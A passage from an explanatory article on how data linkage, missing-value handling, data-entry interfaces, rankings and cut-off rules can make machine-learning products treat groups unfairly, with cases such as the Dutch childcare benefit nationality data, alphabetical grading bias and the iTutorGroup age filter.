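If the lender from the earlier example used these systems, and its customers' names behaved like those in the experiment, the choice would matter a great deal. With Ditto, it would approve 35.4% of the Chinese group and 51.0% of the German group, which fails the four-fifths rule. With the random forest, the figures would be 57.6% and 53.4%. Changing the linkage software would reverse the gap without any change to the lending model. (These figures ignore false links, which would change them somewhat.)

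The experiment measured the effect only in the matcher's output. The errors in its records were random typing mistakes, equally common in both groups. Real databases contain different mistakes for different people, such as changed surnames and inconsistent spellings, so the real gaps between groups could be larger or smaller.

The other constructed data set imitated an airport no-fly list, where a match harms the passenger. Black people made up 52% of the list but only 20% of the passengers. For all the neural systems, a higher share of declared matches were wrong for Black people than for white people. The shares were 31% and 22% for Ditto, and 19% and 5% for MCAN. The simpler learning methods that could handle the data made no errors.

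Shahbazi and colleagues interpret this as a much higher chance that a Black passenger can't board. That goes a little too far, since the percentages describe people the system has already flagged and don't give the chance that an innocent passenger gets flagged. That chance also depends on how many innocent passengers are in each group.

Fairness can also depend on settings around the matcher, such as the threshold, which is the similarity score a pair of records needs to count as a match. In a test on song records, Ditto treated all musical genres fairly with the threshold at 0.60 but treated seven of them unfairly at 0.65. Genres aren't protected attributes, but the result suggests that a matcher found fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

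### Nationality data that the Dutch tax office kept

A database can also cause trouble by keeping information that its owner no longer needs. A well-documented case involves the department of the Dutch tax office that pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its findings on the department's use of nationality data.

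Until 6 January 2014, the national population register recorded any second nationality that Dutch citizens held. Its replacement records only their Dutch nationality. The tax office had a copy of the register, and the director of the benefits department said that the old entries disappeared from that copy in early 2015. But the department's benefits system held another copy. Engineers had loaded the data into it in November 2010 and had only applied changes since then. Nobody had removed the old second nationalities from it.

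NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the system still listed over 1.4 million people with dual nationality in May 2018. In January 2020 it listed 110,000, of whom only 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. The tax office seems not to have known what data it held. In July 2017 it told the authority that it had none on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants, and the director withdrew that statement almost two years later.

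News reports linked these records to the selection of parents for checks. The Associated Press (2020) wrote that the tax office had targeted people for investigation because they held two nationalities. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found something different about the department's risk model.

The model dated from 2013 and was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It combined a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, into a risk score from 0 to 1. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but couldn't see which indicators had raised a score. A check could delay payment, and staff often asked parents for documents.

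One indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. A Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted as Dutch, so the leftover records did not affect this indicator. The director said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The authority confirmed that the model used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax office said the model had used it since 2013.

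The authority judged the indicator unlawful and discriminatory because it had no objective justification. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence in the Netherlands, which the model had no indicator for.

The authority's report also reproduces part of the model's points table from May 2018. One value of the nationality indicator was worth 8 points and the other −1. A missing or unknown nationality was also worth 8. Given the director's statement about risk, the 8-point value presumably meant "not Dutch". If so, missing nationality data counted against an applicant as much as not being Dutch.

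The department dropped the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications, not for reasons of fairness. The department removed it completely in April 2019, according to a government letter in the Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch official record.

Staff could also access second nationalities in other ways. Case handlers could see them on their screens. The government denied to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that case handlers had selected people on that basis, and noted that the authority had not found this either. Investigators of organised fraud could retrieve both nationality fields for everyone connected with a suspicious report. In two investigations, they requested the details of all applicants with a particular nationality. The authority judged the use of nationality in these fraud investigations discriminatory too.

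The leftover second nationalities were a storage fault, and some of them reached investigators, but the risk model did not use them. The Dutch or non-Dutch indicator did affect the model's scores, but a points table can't show how many more foreign parents faced a check because of it. Measuring that would require removing the indicator, retraining the model and scoring the same applications again.

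The tax office said it had deleted all dual-nationality data by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and it was later fined €2.75 million. The wider practice continued, and in its annual report for 2023 the authority warned that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

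### Deleting incomplete rows

Most training methods can't use a row with an empty cell, so developers either delete such rows, which takes one line of code, or fill the gaps. Suppose a data set has 1,000 people from group A, 5% of them with incomplete records, and 200 from group B, 25% of them with incomplete records. Deleting the incomplete rows removes 50 people from each group, which reduces group B's share of the data from about 17% to 14%.

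| | Group A | Group B | B's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 1,000 | 200 | 16.7% |
| Incomplete records | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After deletion | 950 | 150 | 13.6% |

A drop from 16.7% to 13.6% may not matter much, but deleting records causes a more serious problem if the deleted people differ from those who remain. Suppose half of the 200 people in group B repaid their loans. If 40 of the 50 people with incomplete records repaid, the remaining data contain 60 repayers out of 150, so B's repayment rate appears to be 40%. If only 10 of the 50 repaid, the rate appears to be 60%. A model trained on the remaining data would overestimate B's risk in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

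If the code that deletes records also runs when the product is in use, a quarter of group B's applicants would get no score, compared with one in twenty of group A's.

Missing values usually follow a pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For each column, they used a person's other answers to predict whether the value would be missing. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, in 91% of the columns.

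Developers can't assume that deleting records with missing values removes a random sample. Zhu and colleagues give a medical example, in which a "low-risk" flag leads to fewer laboratory tests and also correlates with insurance status and demographics. But gaps don't necessarily follow race or sex, and some may have an innocent cause, such as a blank wage for somebody without a job.

### Measuring what each preparation step does

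A developer can find out how much a cleaning step contributes to unfairness by removing it and seeing what changes. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, did this for 69 steps in 37 real data-preparation programs. For each step, they built a second version of the program without it, trained both versions on the same 70% of the data and compared their predictions for the other 30%. When they couldn't remove a step, they replaced it with a standard alternative. They repeated each experiment ten times.

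One of their measures counts the people whose prediction becomes favourable because of the step, and subtracts those whose prediction becomes unfavourable. The result is the group's net gain. The effect of the step is then

(net gain in group u ÷ size of u) − (net gain in group p ÷ size of p)

where u is the disadvantaged group and p the advantaged one. A positive number means that the step favours the disadvantaged group. Since a group's net gain divided by its size is simply the change in its selection rate, this number equals the change in the statistical parity gap. Three other versions of the measure use the true outcomes as well.

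One program in the study predicted good or bad credit from German bank data, after a step that kept only the most informative columns. This step changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 1.1% of the women and 3.6% of the men, so it favoured women. With all its preparation steps, the program favoured women by 0.5 percentage points. Without them, it favoured men by 11.7 points. Removing a biased step can therefore make the whole program less fair if the step was offsetting a bias elsewhere.

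Biswas and Rajan found that deleting records with missing values introduced bias, and that filling in the values introduced less. Their evidence comes mainly from programs that predicted which Titanic passengers survived, using records in which a fifth of the rows had gaps. Two programs that deleted those rows became biased by sex, while two that filled the gaps with averages or common values were less biased. The data set has only 891 passengers, and Biswas and Rajan note that results on their smaller data sets were unstable.

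Three popular toolkits for measuring fairness, AIF360, Aequitas and Themis-ML, discarded rows or columns with missing values. A tester who used them could remove many members of a group before checking how the model treated that group.

Several other routine steps had an effect:

- Creating a new column could have a large one. A program that extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the Titanic passengers' names became strongly biased between men and women, probably because a title reveals a person's sex.
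- Turning categories into numbers caused bias when the code simply numbered them, which implies an order that doesn't exist. One program numbered 667 different family names this way. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column did not change fairness.
- Resampling, which balances the outcomes in the data by adding artificial rows or removing real ones, caused the most bias of all. It increased bias in three of the four data sets tested, although developers often use it in the hope of making a model fairer.

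Rescaling the numbers in a column was usually harmless, but the same rescaling step had opposite effects in two credit programs that used different learning methods. Developers therefore can't assume that a step found to be fair in one product will be fair in another.

Deleting a larger share of one group's records does not always cause a visible gap between groups. ProPublica journalists used the COMPAS data set to study predictions of reoffending in Florida. Their program filtered out defendants who had more than 30 days between screening and arrest, and earlier researchers had pointed out that this removed proportionally more men than women. Biswas and Rajan found that the filtering changed the fairness measures by less than 0.005. But they name race as the protected attribute for this data set, so their result may not show whether the filtering affected fairness between men and women.

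All these effects extend no further than the model's output. Chen and colleagues count preparation code as part of the ML program in their fairness-testing survey, but deleting incomplete rows causes the same harm whether a developer does it in the database or in the training script. Whether anyone tests the step therefore matters more than how it is classified.

In *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020), Schelter and Stoyanovich argue that better software support, such as tools that track rows through preparation code, can help developers avoid bias from data-engineering decisions. Voria, Di Matteo and colleagues plan to search automatically for combinations of ordinary preparation steps that make a model both fairer and more accurate. Their 2024 paper, *Data Preparation for Fairness-Performance Trade-Offs*, describes the study's design and has no results yet.

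### Filling the gaps

Filling in missing values keeps everybody in the data, but it can record false values for one group more than for another. Return to the 1,000 people in A and 200 in B, and suppose that the missing value is income. Members of A earn 40,000 on average and members of B earn 30,000, whether or not their records are complete. A common method fills every gap with the average of the known values:

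(950 × 40,000 + 150 × 30,000) ÷ 1,100 ≈ 38,600

The 50 members of A with incomplete records now appear, on average, about 1,400 poorer than they are, and the 50 in B appear about 8,600 richer. Group A dominates the average because it is larger and has fewer gaps. The error might help members of B get a loan but stop them from getting a benefit.

Using each group's own average would correct this error, but the developer would have to know everyone's group and use it in the calculation, which the law or the organisation's rules may not allow. The correction also fails if the people with missing data differ from the rest of their group, for instance because those with irregular earnings tend to leave the income box blank.

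Automated cleaning tools choose and apply such repairs without a person looking at each case. Guha and colleagues evaluated these tools, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the evaluation assumed the same pattern of errors in the training and test data. This assumption can easily fail in real products. If a bank trains on old paper applications and then launches a web form, the gaps will probably be in different customers' records, and a repair that was fair on the old records might not be fair on the new ones.

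Zhu and colleagues built a tool called Savage that creates realistic errors, such as wages that are missing more often for uninsured patients, and searches for the pattern that most harms a model's accuracy or fairness. It tests the cleaning code and the model together, so it also tests how well the cleaning handles the errors. The errors it found severely harmed performance when they affected only around 5% of the data, and they did far more damage than random errors. Savage looks for the worst case, so the gaps in an ordinary database should usually do less harm.

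## How do interfaces bias the data that people enter?

The design of a data-entry screen can skew records even when they are complete, correctly linked and carefully cleaned. It affects who finishes a task, what they can express and, when someone has to judge many people in a row, the order in which they judge them.

All of this affects the model. People who give up, like the women who reached the broken page of the loan form, are missing from the training data. The answers of those who finish become the model's inputs, and their judgements of other people often become its labels, the outcomes it learns to predict. For instance, a company that wants a model to recommend good plumbers usually has to rely on customers' ratings given on a scale that a designer chose, because it rarely has a direct measure of good plumbing.

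### Five stars or a thumb

In 2025, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles published a *Nature* study of an online platform that matches customers with home-repair workers. Franklin reports in *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system* that the study covered 100,759 completed jobs and 69,971 customer ratings from the United States and Canada. The researchers kept the platform's name confidential.

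Customers originally rated each worker from one to five stars. Then the platform suddenly replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change, so customers and workers could not adjust their behaviour in advance. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* compares ratings and income by race before and after the switch.

| | White workers | Non-white workers |
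|---|---|---|
| Average under five stars | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Share of ratings with five stars | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Income under five stars | $1.00 | $0.91 |
| Share of ratings with a thumbs up | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Even a difference of 0.07 stars mattered because the platform used ratings to calculate pay. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *When star ratings turn sour*, a lower average rating reduced the share of revenue that a worker kept from later jobs.

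A hypothetical pay rule shows how this can turn a tiny gap in ratings into a large gap in income. Suppose workers who average at least 4.75 stars keep 55% of a job's price, and everyone else keeps 50%. On a $200 job, a worker with 4.79 stars earns $110 and one with 4.72 earns $100, or about 91 cents for every dollar the first worker earns. Most customers on the real platform gave five stars, so a four-star rating pulled a worker's average down even if the customer meant it as praise.

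After the switch, the gap in top ratings almost disappeared, and workers who joined the platform from then on showed no racial difference in earnings for the same job. Earlier workers, whom the earnings finding doesn't cover, presumably still had averages that included their old star ratings. If so, changing the screen corrected only the new data, and a model trained on the full history would still learn from the old gap.

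The reason the gap in ratings closed is less obvious. Customers may have become less biased when they only had to decide whether the work was good. Or they may have been as biased as before, but the new scale could not record it, since customers who would have given four stars and those who would have given five would both give a thumbs up. A coarser scale would also make a real difference in the quality of the work harder to see. The platform also changed its question along with the scale, asking whether the customer would use the worker again.

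The researchers ran follow-up experiments online that help to separate these explanations. Participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers, so quality could not explain a gap in ratings. The researchers also measured participants' "modern racist beliefs", meaning a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. On a five-star scale, participants who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings. Their beliefs affected their ratings less when they rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

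The researchers told another group to use the five stars but to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who used five stars without it. These participants could still record small differences, so a coarser scale can't be the whole explanation. DeCelles told the Erb Institute, in *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, that she found this the study's most interesting result.

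The evidence that the interface caused the gap in ratings is therefore fairly strong, but it has limits. The study covered only male workers on one platform. Nobody randomly assigned customers to the two scales, so another change at the same time could have contributed to the gap. The online experiments used artificial scenarios, and the researchers warn that people who know they are in a study may hide their prejudices.

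The gap may not have closed completely either. Before the switch, 16.6% of ratings for non-white workers were below the top mark, compared with 13.1% for white workers, so the rate was about 27% higher for non-white workers. Afterwards the rates were 4.6% and 4.1%, so it was still about 12% higher. The remaining difference of half a percentage point may be due to chance.

Thumbs also carry less information than stars. Out of 1,000 ratings, roughly 150 used to fall below the top mark, and now only about 45 do. A model trained to recommend workers would have fewer examples of unsatisfied customers and would be worse at distinguishing a competent plumber from an excellent one. The researchers doubt that stars ever measured such differences well. Where a platform needs more detail, they suggest replacing the overall score with several clearly defined yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plumber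 arrived on time and whether the leak stopped.

Unlike most of the evidence on sensors and databases, this study tracks the effect through to people's income. But the ratings were used to calculate pay, and the study did not test a trained model.

### Grading from A to Z

The order in which a screen lists options affects which ones people choose, as it did with airline bookings. Order can also affect how strictly people judge. Many universities use Canvas, a website where students submit assignments and teachers grade them. Its grading screen sorts students by surname by default, so a teacher who follows that order grades Adams first and Zimmerman last.

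Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied eight years of grades at a large American public university. They began with 30 million grades that human graders gave to 144,405 students. They removed very small and very large assignments, pass-or-fail grading and marks for attendance, which left about 10 million records. To compare assignments with different scales, they converted each grade into standard deviations (SD) from the assignment's average. They also controlled for students' earlier grades, sex, ethnicity and other characteristics.

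Grades fell steadily as graders worked through a queue. The table shows the change in grades relative to the first ten submissions, and how often students with names at each end of the alphabet appeared in each position.

| Position in the queue | Change in grade | Surnames A–E | Surnames U–Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 66% | 25% |
| 11–20 | −0.05 SD | 20% | 34% |
| 21–30 | −0.08 SD | 8% | 19% |
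| 31–40 | −0.11 SD | 4% | 12% |
| 41–50 | −0.15 SD | 2% | 7% |
| 51–60 | −0.21 SD | 1% | 3% |

With the default order, the same students are graded late every time, whereas a random order would roughly even out the effect among students. When graders followed the alphabet, students whose surnames began with A had an average position of 8, and those with Z averaged 40.

The researchers compared three kinds of grading to test whether the order was responsible. In over 40% of cases, the order closely followed the alphabet. In about 20%, it had almost no relation to surnames because the grader had moved around the list. A smaller number of graders had worked backwards from Z to A. Compared with the nearly random order, alphabetical grading raised grades for early surnames and lowered them for late ones, while backward grading did the reverse. Prejudice against late surnames, or worse work by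 those students, would not explain why reversing the order reversed the gap.

The backward graders chose their own order, so this is not quite an experiment, but it is hard to think of another explanation for the reversal. The fall in grades along the queue is easier to question, because a grader who jumps around the list might leave weak or difficult work until last. A grader who follows the alphabet can't do this, so the comparison between surnames is more convincing.

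News reports put the surname gap at 0.6 points out of 100. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students*, students with surnames from A to E gained 0.3 points and those with surnames late in the alphabet lost 0.3 points. The 2023 paper is inconsistent about the size. Its text reports that U–Z students lost 0.15 SD under alphabetical grading, but its chart shows a loss of less than 0.02.

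The chart is almost certainly right. Multiplying the table's changes by each group's shares gives an average loss of about 0.02 standard deviations (SD) for A–E and 0.06 for U–Z, a gap of 0.04. The text implies a gap of 0.3 SD, which would equal 0.6 points only if grades on a typical assignment had an SD of two points out of 100. So the harm to an average student on one assignment is small, although the researchers found that it carried over into final course grades. A student near the end of a long queue loses considerably more.

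The researchers suggest that graders get tired. Submissions graded later also received more negative and less polite comments, and more of those students asked for regrading, even after the researchers controlled for the grade. That fits fatigue better than the idea that graders become better at spotting mistakes. But the study did not measure tiredness, and the researchers say laboratory experiments are needed to establish the mechanism. The surname gap was clearest in the humanities and social sciences, where grading is more subjective. All the data came from one university and one grading system.

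Comparing plain averages would have hidden the problem, because U–Z students had the highest average grades of any surname group in the stored data. They apparently did slightly better work, which more than offset the effect of their place in the queue.

### What a model would learn from those grades

Pei and colleagues did not train a model on the grades or measure the effect on one. A little algebra shows what would probably happen if a university used them to train an automatic essay grader. Each stored grade is roughly

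grade = quality − penalty for position + random error

A model trained to predict grades from a set of inputs x learns the average grade that goes with those inputs:

average grade given x = average quality given x − average penalty given x

The result depends on the model's input, x. If x includes the student's surname, the model can learn the penalty that tired graders gave to late surnames, and will deduct marks from a student named Zimmerman. If x is only the essay, and students with late surnames write like everybody else, the average penalty is the same for all essays, so the model grades everyone slightly low but treats the groups equally.

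The third possibility is that some features of the writing are more common among students with late surnames. At this university, 31% of U–Z students were Asian, compared with 14% of A–E students, and 25% were international students, compared with 8%. Suppose 60% of the students who use a certain phrase have late surnames, compared with 20% of those who don't. If having a late surname lowers a student's grade by 0.6 points, the model would learn to deduct 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points for the phrase. The deduction is tiny, but it would apply to everyone who uses the phrase, including students with early surnames.

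A tester who checks the model against other grades from the same system would not notice the penalty, because those grades contain it too. A model that reproduced the penalty would score slightly better than one that did not. To detect the penalty, the tester needs a sample of essays that people have graded again in random order.

Pei and colleagues recommend that grading systems shuffle submissions. Graders would still get tired, but the penalty would no longer fall on the same people. In the earlier sensor equation, shuffling turns a constant error for one group into a random error, which averages out. Shuffling would improve only future grades. When the researchers collected their data, Canvas could not randomise the order. Graders could sort by submission time, but the setting was hard to find and they used it for under 0.5% of submissions.

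### A video interview without subtitles

An interface can also prevent people from giving their best answers. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit. She had applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit required a video interview on HireVue's platform. A recorded interviewer asks questions, and applicants record their answers within a time limit.

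According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. knew that parts of the interview had no subtitles, so she asked Intuit for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but when she started the interview, she found no such option. She relied on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email with advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

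The complaint also makes a claim about a model. It says that HireVue's platform can automatically transcribe applicants' speech and score the text, and that speech recognition works badly for deaf speakers. It cites a 2024 study in which several systems got about half the words wrong. The ACLU adds that Intuit already had reason to know about this problem. Software that checked whether D.K. followed her script on customer calls had misinterpreted her accented speech and reported that she was departing from the script. Her managers responded by moving her from phone calls to text chat.

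HireVue and Intuit both told HR Dive the complaint was entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said it was based on a wrong assumption about the technology because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

Friedman's reply addresses the claim about automatic scoring but not the one about subtitles. If he is right, no HireVue model scored D.K., and any unfairness in the interview came from the screen, the captions or the people who assessed her. If the ACLU is right, D.K. may have misunderstood a question and the software may then have misrecognized words in her answer, compounding the problem. The complaint's claim of automatic scoring rests partly on weak evidence, the feedback email, which D.K. believed was machine-written because of its return address and generic wording.

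No finding against either company has emerged. Public Justice's page on the case, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, gives no outcome, and a 2026 legal overview, Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, still describes the ACLU's claims as allegations. The ACLU has continued to challenge hiring software, filing a complaint in California in October 2026 about Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU (2026) argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people.

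Whoever is right about D.K., missing subtitles can damage training data. Suppose an employer stores each answer with the assessor's score and later trains a model on them. If an applicant mishears a question and gives an answer that doesn't fit it, the database records a low score. Unless it also records that the question had no subtitles, the model can't distinguish a misheard question from poor judgement. It might learn that features common in deaf applicants' answers predict bad managers. An employer could test whether caption quality affects scores by giving deaf applicants accurate captions for some questions and automatic ones for others, then having assessors score the answers without knowing which captions were used.

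### Inspecting a screen with GenderMag

Interface designers can look for some of these problems before they collect any data. GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is a method that Margaret Burnett of Oregon State University and her colleagues developed for finding features of software that suit some ways of solving problems better than others. It considers five ways in which users differ:

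- why they use technology, for its own sake or just to get something done
- whether they gather all the information first or act on the first promising clue
- how confident they are with computers
- how willing they are to take risks
- whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering

Research on software use has found that these traits differ on average between women and men, with much overlap. The method represents these traits with three invented users. Abi uses technology only when she needs it, reads everything first, doubts her computer skills, avoids risks and prefers step-by-step instructions. Tim is nearly her opposite, and Pat falls in between.

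A team picks one of these users and a task, then goes through the screens one action at a time. At each step, the team asks whether Abi would know what to do and whether, after doing it, she would know she was making progress. It records the answer and the trait behind it. In a loan application, users might not be able to tell whether a button marked "Continue" submits the form or starts a credit check. Tim would press it to find out. Abi might stop there, and her application would never reach the bank's database. The bank could fix this by stating on the page what the button does and letting applicants go back.

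Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested whether such fixes work in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (2019). Two researchers used GenderMag to inspect a commercial software product, and the team changed the design to remove the problems they found. Participants then used either the original or the new version. Both women and men succeeded more often with the new version, and the gap between them disappeared. Men probably benefited because many of them are cautious or unsure with computers. The experiment measured whether people completed their tasks, but not the effect on stored data or on a model.

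The method may reinforce the stereotypes it is meant to counteract. A team that imagines a hesitant woman called Abi may come to associate hesitation with women. Averages for women and men also provide little information about any one person, and none about people who are neither. A team could avoid much of this by dropping the names and checking each screen directly against the five traits.

The method's narrow scope is probably a more serious limitation for a tester. Checking for the five traits wouldn't lead a team to notice that a question has no subtitles, that four stars count as a bad mark or that Zimmerman always comes last. An inspection also only predicts where users will struggle, so the team still has to watch real people use the screen.

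## How can screens and rules make a model's output unfair?

After a model scores a loan applicant or a job candidate, other parts of the product turn the score into a result. A screen arranges the candidates, a rule determines who advances, and often a person makes the final choice. Sometimes a customer also has to switch the model on. Each of these steps can create a gap in results between groups even when the scores are accurate.

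### Position in a list

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, which researchers call position bias. An item's exposure is the attention it gets because of where and how it appears. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) showed that ranking can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in exposure.

Suppose a recruitment website ranks six engineers, three from group A and three from group B. Each score is the share of employers who would consider that person suitable. A common assumption is that attention falls with rank according to

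exposure = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + rank)

| Rank | Group | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The average exposure is 0.71 for group A and 0.39 for group B, so A gets about 1.8 times as much attention, although its average score is only 4% higher. Singh and Joachims print slightly different scores, but the results they report match these. They also say the disadvantaged group gets 30% less exposure. This is roughly the gap between the groups' shares of the total, 64% and 36%, but B's average exposure is 45% lower than A's.

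The model may have made no mistake here. If its scores are correct, sorting by score gives employers the most useful list. But a correct score can still reflect prejudice, because it only measures what employers want. Singh and Joachims point out that a three-point advantage could come entirely from bias among 3% of employers.

### What a fairer ranking costs

Singh and Joachims propose three conditions that a website could impose on its rankings. The first requires equal average exposure for both groups. The second requires exposure proportional to average score, so A would get about 4% more exposure than B. The third requires clicks proportional to average score. They assume that the chance of a click is exposure multiplied by score, so in this example the third condition leads to nearly equal exposure.

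No single order of the six engineers gives the groups equal exposure, so the website has to vary the order. It could toss a coin for each employer and put all of group A first on heads and all of group B first on tails. A standard measure of a list's value to its users is the sum of each candidate's score multiplied by their exposure. The coin toss lowers that value by about 0.5%.

Singh and Joachims use linear programming, a method for maximising a quantity under fixed conditions, to find the solution that loses the least value. Their program sets the probability of each candidate appearing at each rank, then converts these probabilities into a few complete lists to show at random. Equal exposure requires two lists and loses 0.4% of the value. Proportional exposure loses even less.

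Employers lose little because the candidates are nearly equal. If B's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still put unsuitable people in about every second place, and employers would lose more than a fifth of the list's value. Proportional exposure would be impossible because A would need about 40 times B's exposure, and the ratio can't exceed 1.8 even with B at the bottom.

Ordinary rankings are not always so lopsided. When Singh and Joachims tried their method on news articles from two sources, the ordinary ranking already gave the sources nearly proportional exposure.

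Random lists are fair only on average. An employer who hires once sees only one list, and the lists other employers see do not make up for a group's low position on it. The method also ignores gaps in attention within a group, so A's third candidate may still get much less attention than A's first. All these results are calculations of exposure, and Singh and Joachims did not measure whether anyone got fewer interviews or jobs.

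A website could instead train its model to produce fairer rankings. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) reports that this usually reduces accuracy less than rearranging the results afterwards does.

### How the layout changes attention

These calculations depend on the formula for attention, which suits a simple list. In web search, eye-tracking studies show that people concentrate on the top left of the page. People view regular grids in a similar way, but in image search, where the rows are uneven, they look more at the middle, according to *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026). Research cited in *RecGaze* (2025) also found that attention falls more slowly in image grids and that people skip whole rows.

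Many shopping and streaming sites use carousels, which are rows of items that scroll sideways, each under its own heading. *RecGaze* supplied the first eye-tracking data on how people look at them. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) tested common assumptions, such as that attention fades steadily from the top-left corner and that people look through the items in order, and concluded that those established in web search do not hold for carousels. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) calls the only existing model for predicting clicks in carousels simplistic, because it is a variant of a model built for single lists.

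Suppose the six engineers appear in a grid, with A in the top row and B in the bottom row. People look equally at both rows, but the middle column has an exposure of 1 and the side columns 0.6. Both groups now have the same average exposure, although neither the scores nor the order has changed. Real grids are unlikely to be so even, but the example shows that a designer can change the gap in exposure between the groups without changing the model.

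*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually attract more attention than their position predicts. On a recruitment site, a profile with a bright photograph might draw attention away from its neighbours. A tester should therefore measure attention on the actual screen. Singh and Joachims suggest an experiment for this. A simple version would randomly swap candidates' positions and compare how often employers click on them.

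### Cut-offs and ties

Many products use a rule to turn scores into decisions instead of showing a ranking. Suppose the recruitment website invites everyone who scores at least 0.80. It invites all three candidates from A and none from B. With a cut-off of 0.77, it invites all six, so changing this one setting reduces the gap in selection rates from 100 percentage points to zero.

Rounding can have a similar effect. If the website rounds scores to one decimal place, all six candidates score 0.8 and another rule has to break the tie. Listing the earliest application first favours people who heard about the job early or had a free afternoon to apply. If A's members applied first, they take the top three places and again get 1.8 times B's exposure, this time with identical scores. Sorting by surname would repeat the problem with Canvas's grading queue. A random tie-break avoids both problems.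 Singh and Joachims broke ties this way among their news articles, whose ratings ran only from one to five, by adding a small random amount to each score.

A cut-off in Kentucky's bail system had more serious consequences. Bail is money that a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist that the state used from March 2011 to July 2013 to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss court if released. Its 12 yes-or-no questions gave a score from 0 to 24, but judges learned only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

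From June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Failing to show a sufficient means of support added one point to the score. Two defendants who differed only in this respect could score 13 and 14, and only the one with 13 would get the recommendation. The checklist, which takes the place of the model here, gives them almost the same score, but the cut-off puts them in different risk groups.

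### A filter that people took for AI

An eligibility filter can reject people without using a model's score. In August 2023, iTutorGroup, which teaches English online to students in China, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) called it the agency's first lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring.

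The EEOC (2023) alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, according to the consent decree, the court record of the settlement. The agency said the company had failed to hire Wendy Pincus and more than 200 other qualified applicants in early 2020. Such a filter needs only a date of birth, a sex and a line of code for each age limit. A company could write it without any training data, and retraining a model would not remove it.

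According to HR Dive's account of the EEOC's complaint, the software immediately rejected an applicant who entered her real date of birth. About a day later she applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical information, and the company offered her an interview.

Her second application changed only her age, so it is good evidence that age affected the result. It can't show which part of the software was responsible, because either a fixed rule or a trained model could have used her age. To find out, a tester could submit applications from women aged 53 to 57 with strong and weak qualifications. If every application failed from a certain age upwards, however strong it was, a fixed rule would be the likely cause. Some models' outputs also change abruptly at particular values, so the tester would still need to read the code.

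Real applicants allegedly lost the chance of a job, but iTutorGroup denied the allegations in the settlement, and no court ruled on them.

### How people respond to a risk score

When a person makes the final decision, the effect of a score depends on how that person uses it. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *Disparate Interactions* with 554 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real American defendants and predicted how likely each defendant was to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. A control group saw only the descriptions, while the other participants also saw a model's risk score. The descriptions mentioned race, which the model did not use.

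Both sets of participants judged the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could calculate the score's influence on predictions about each one:

influence = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

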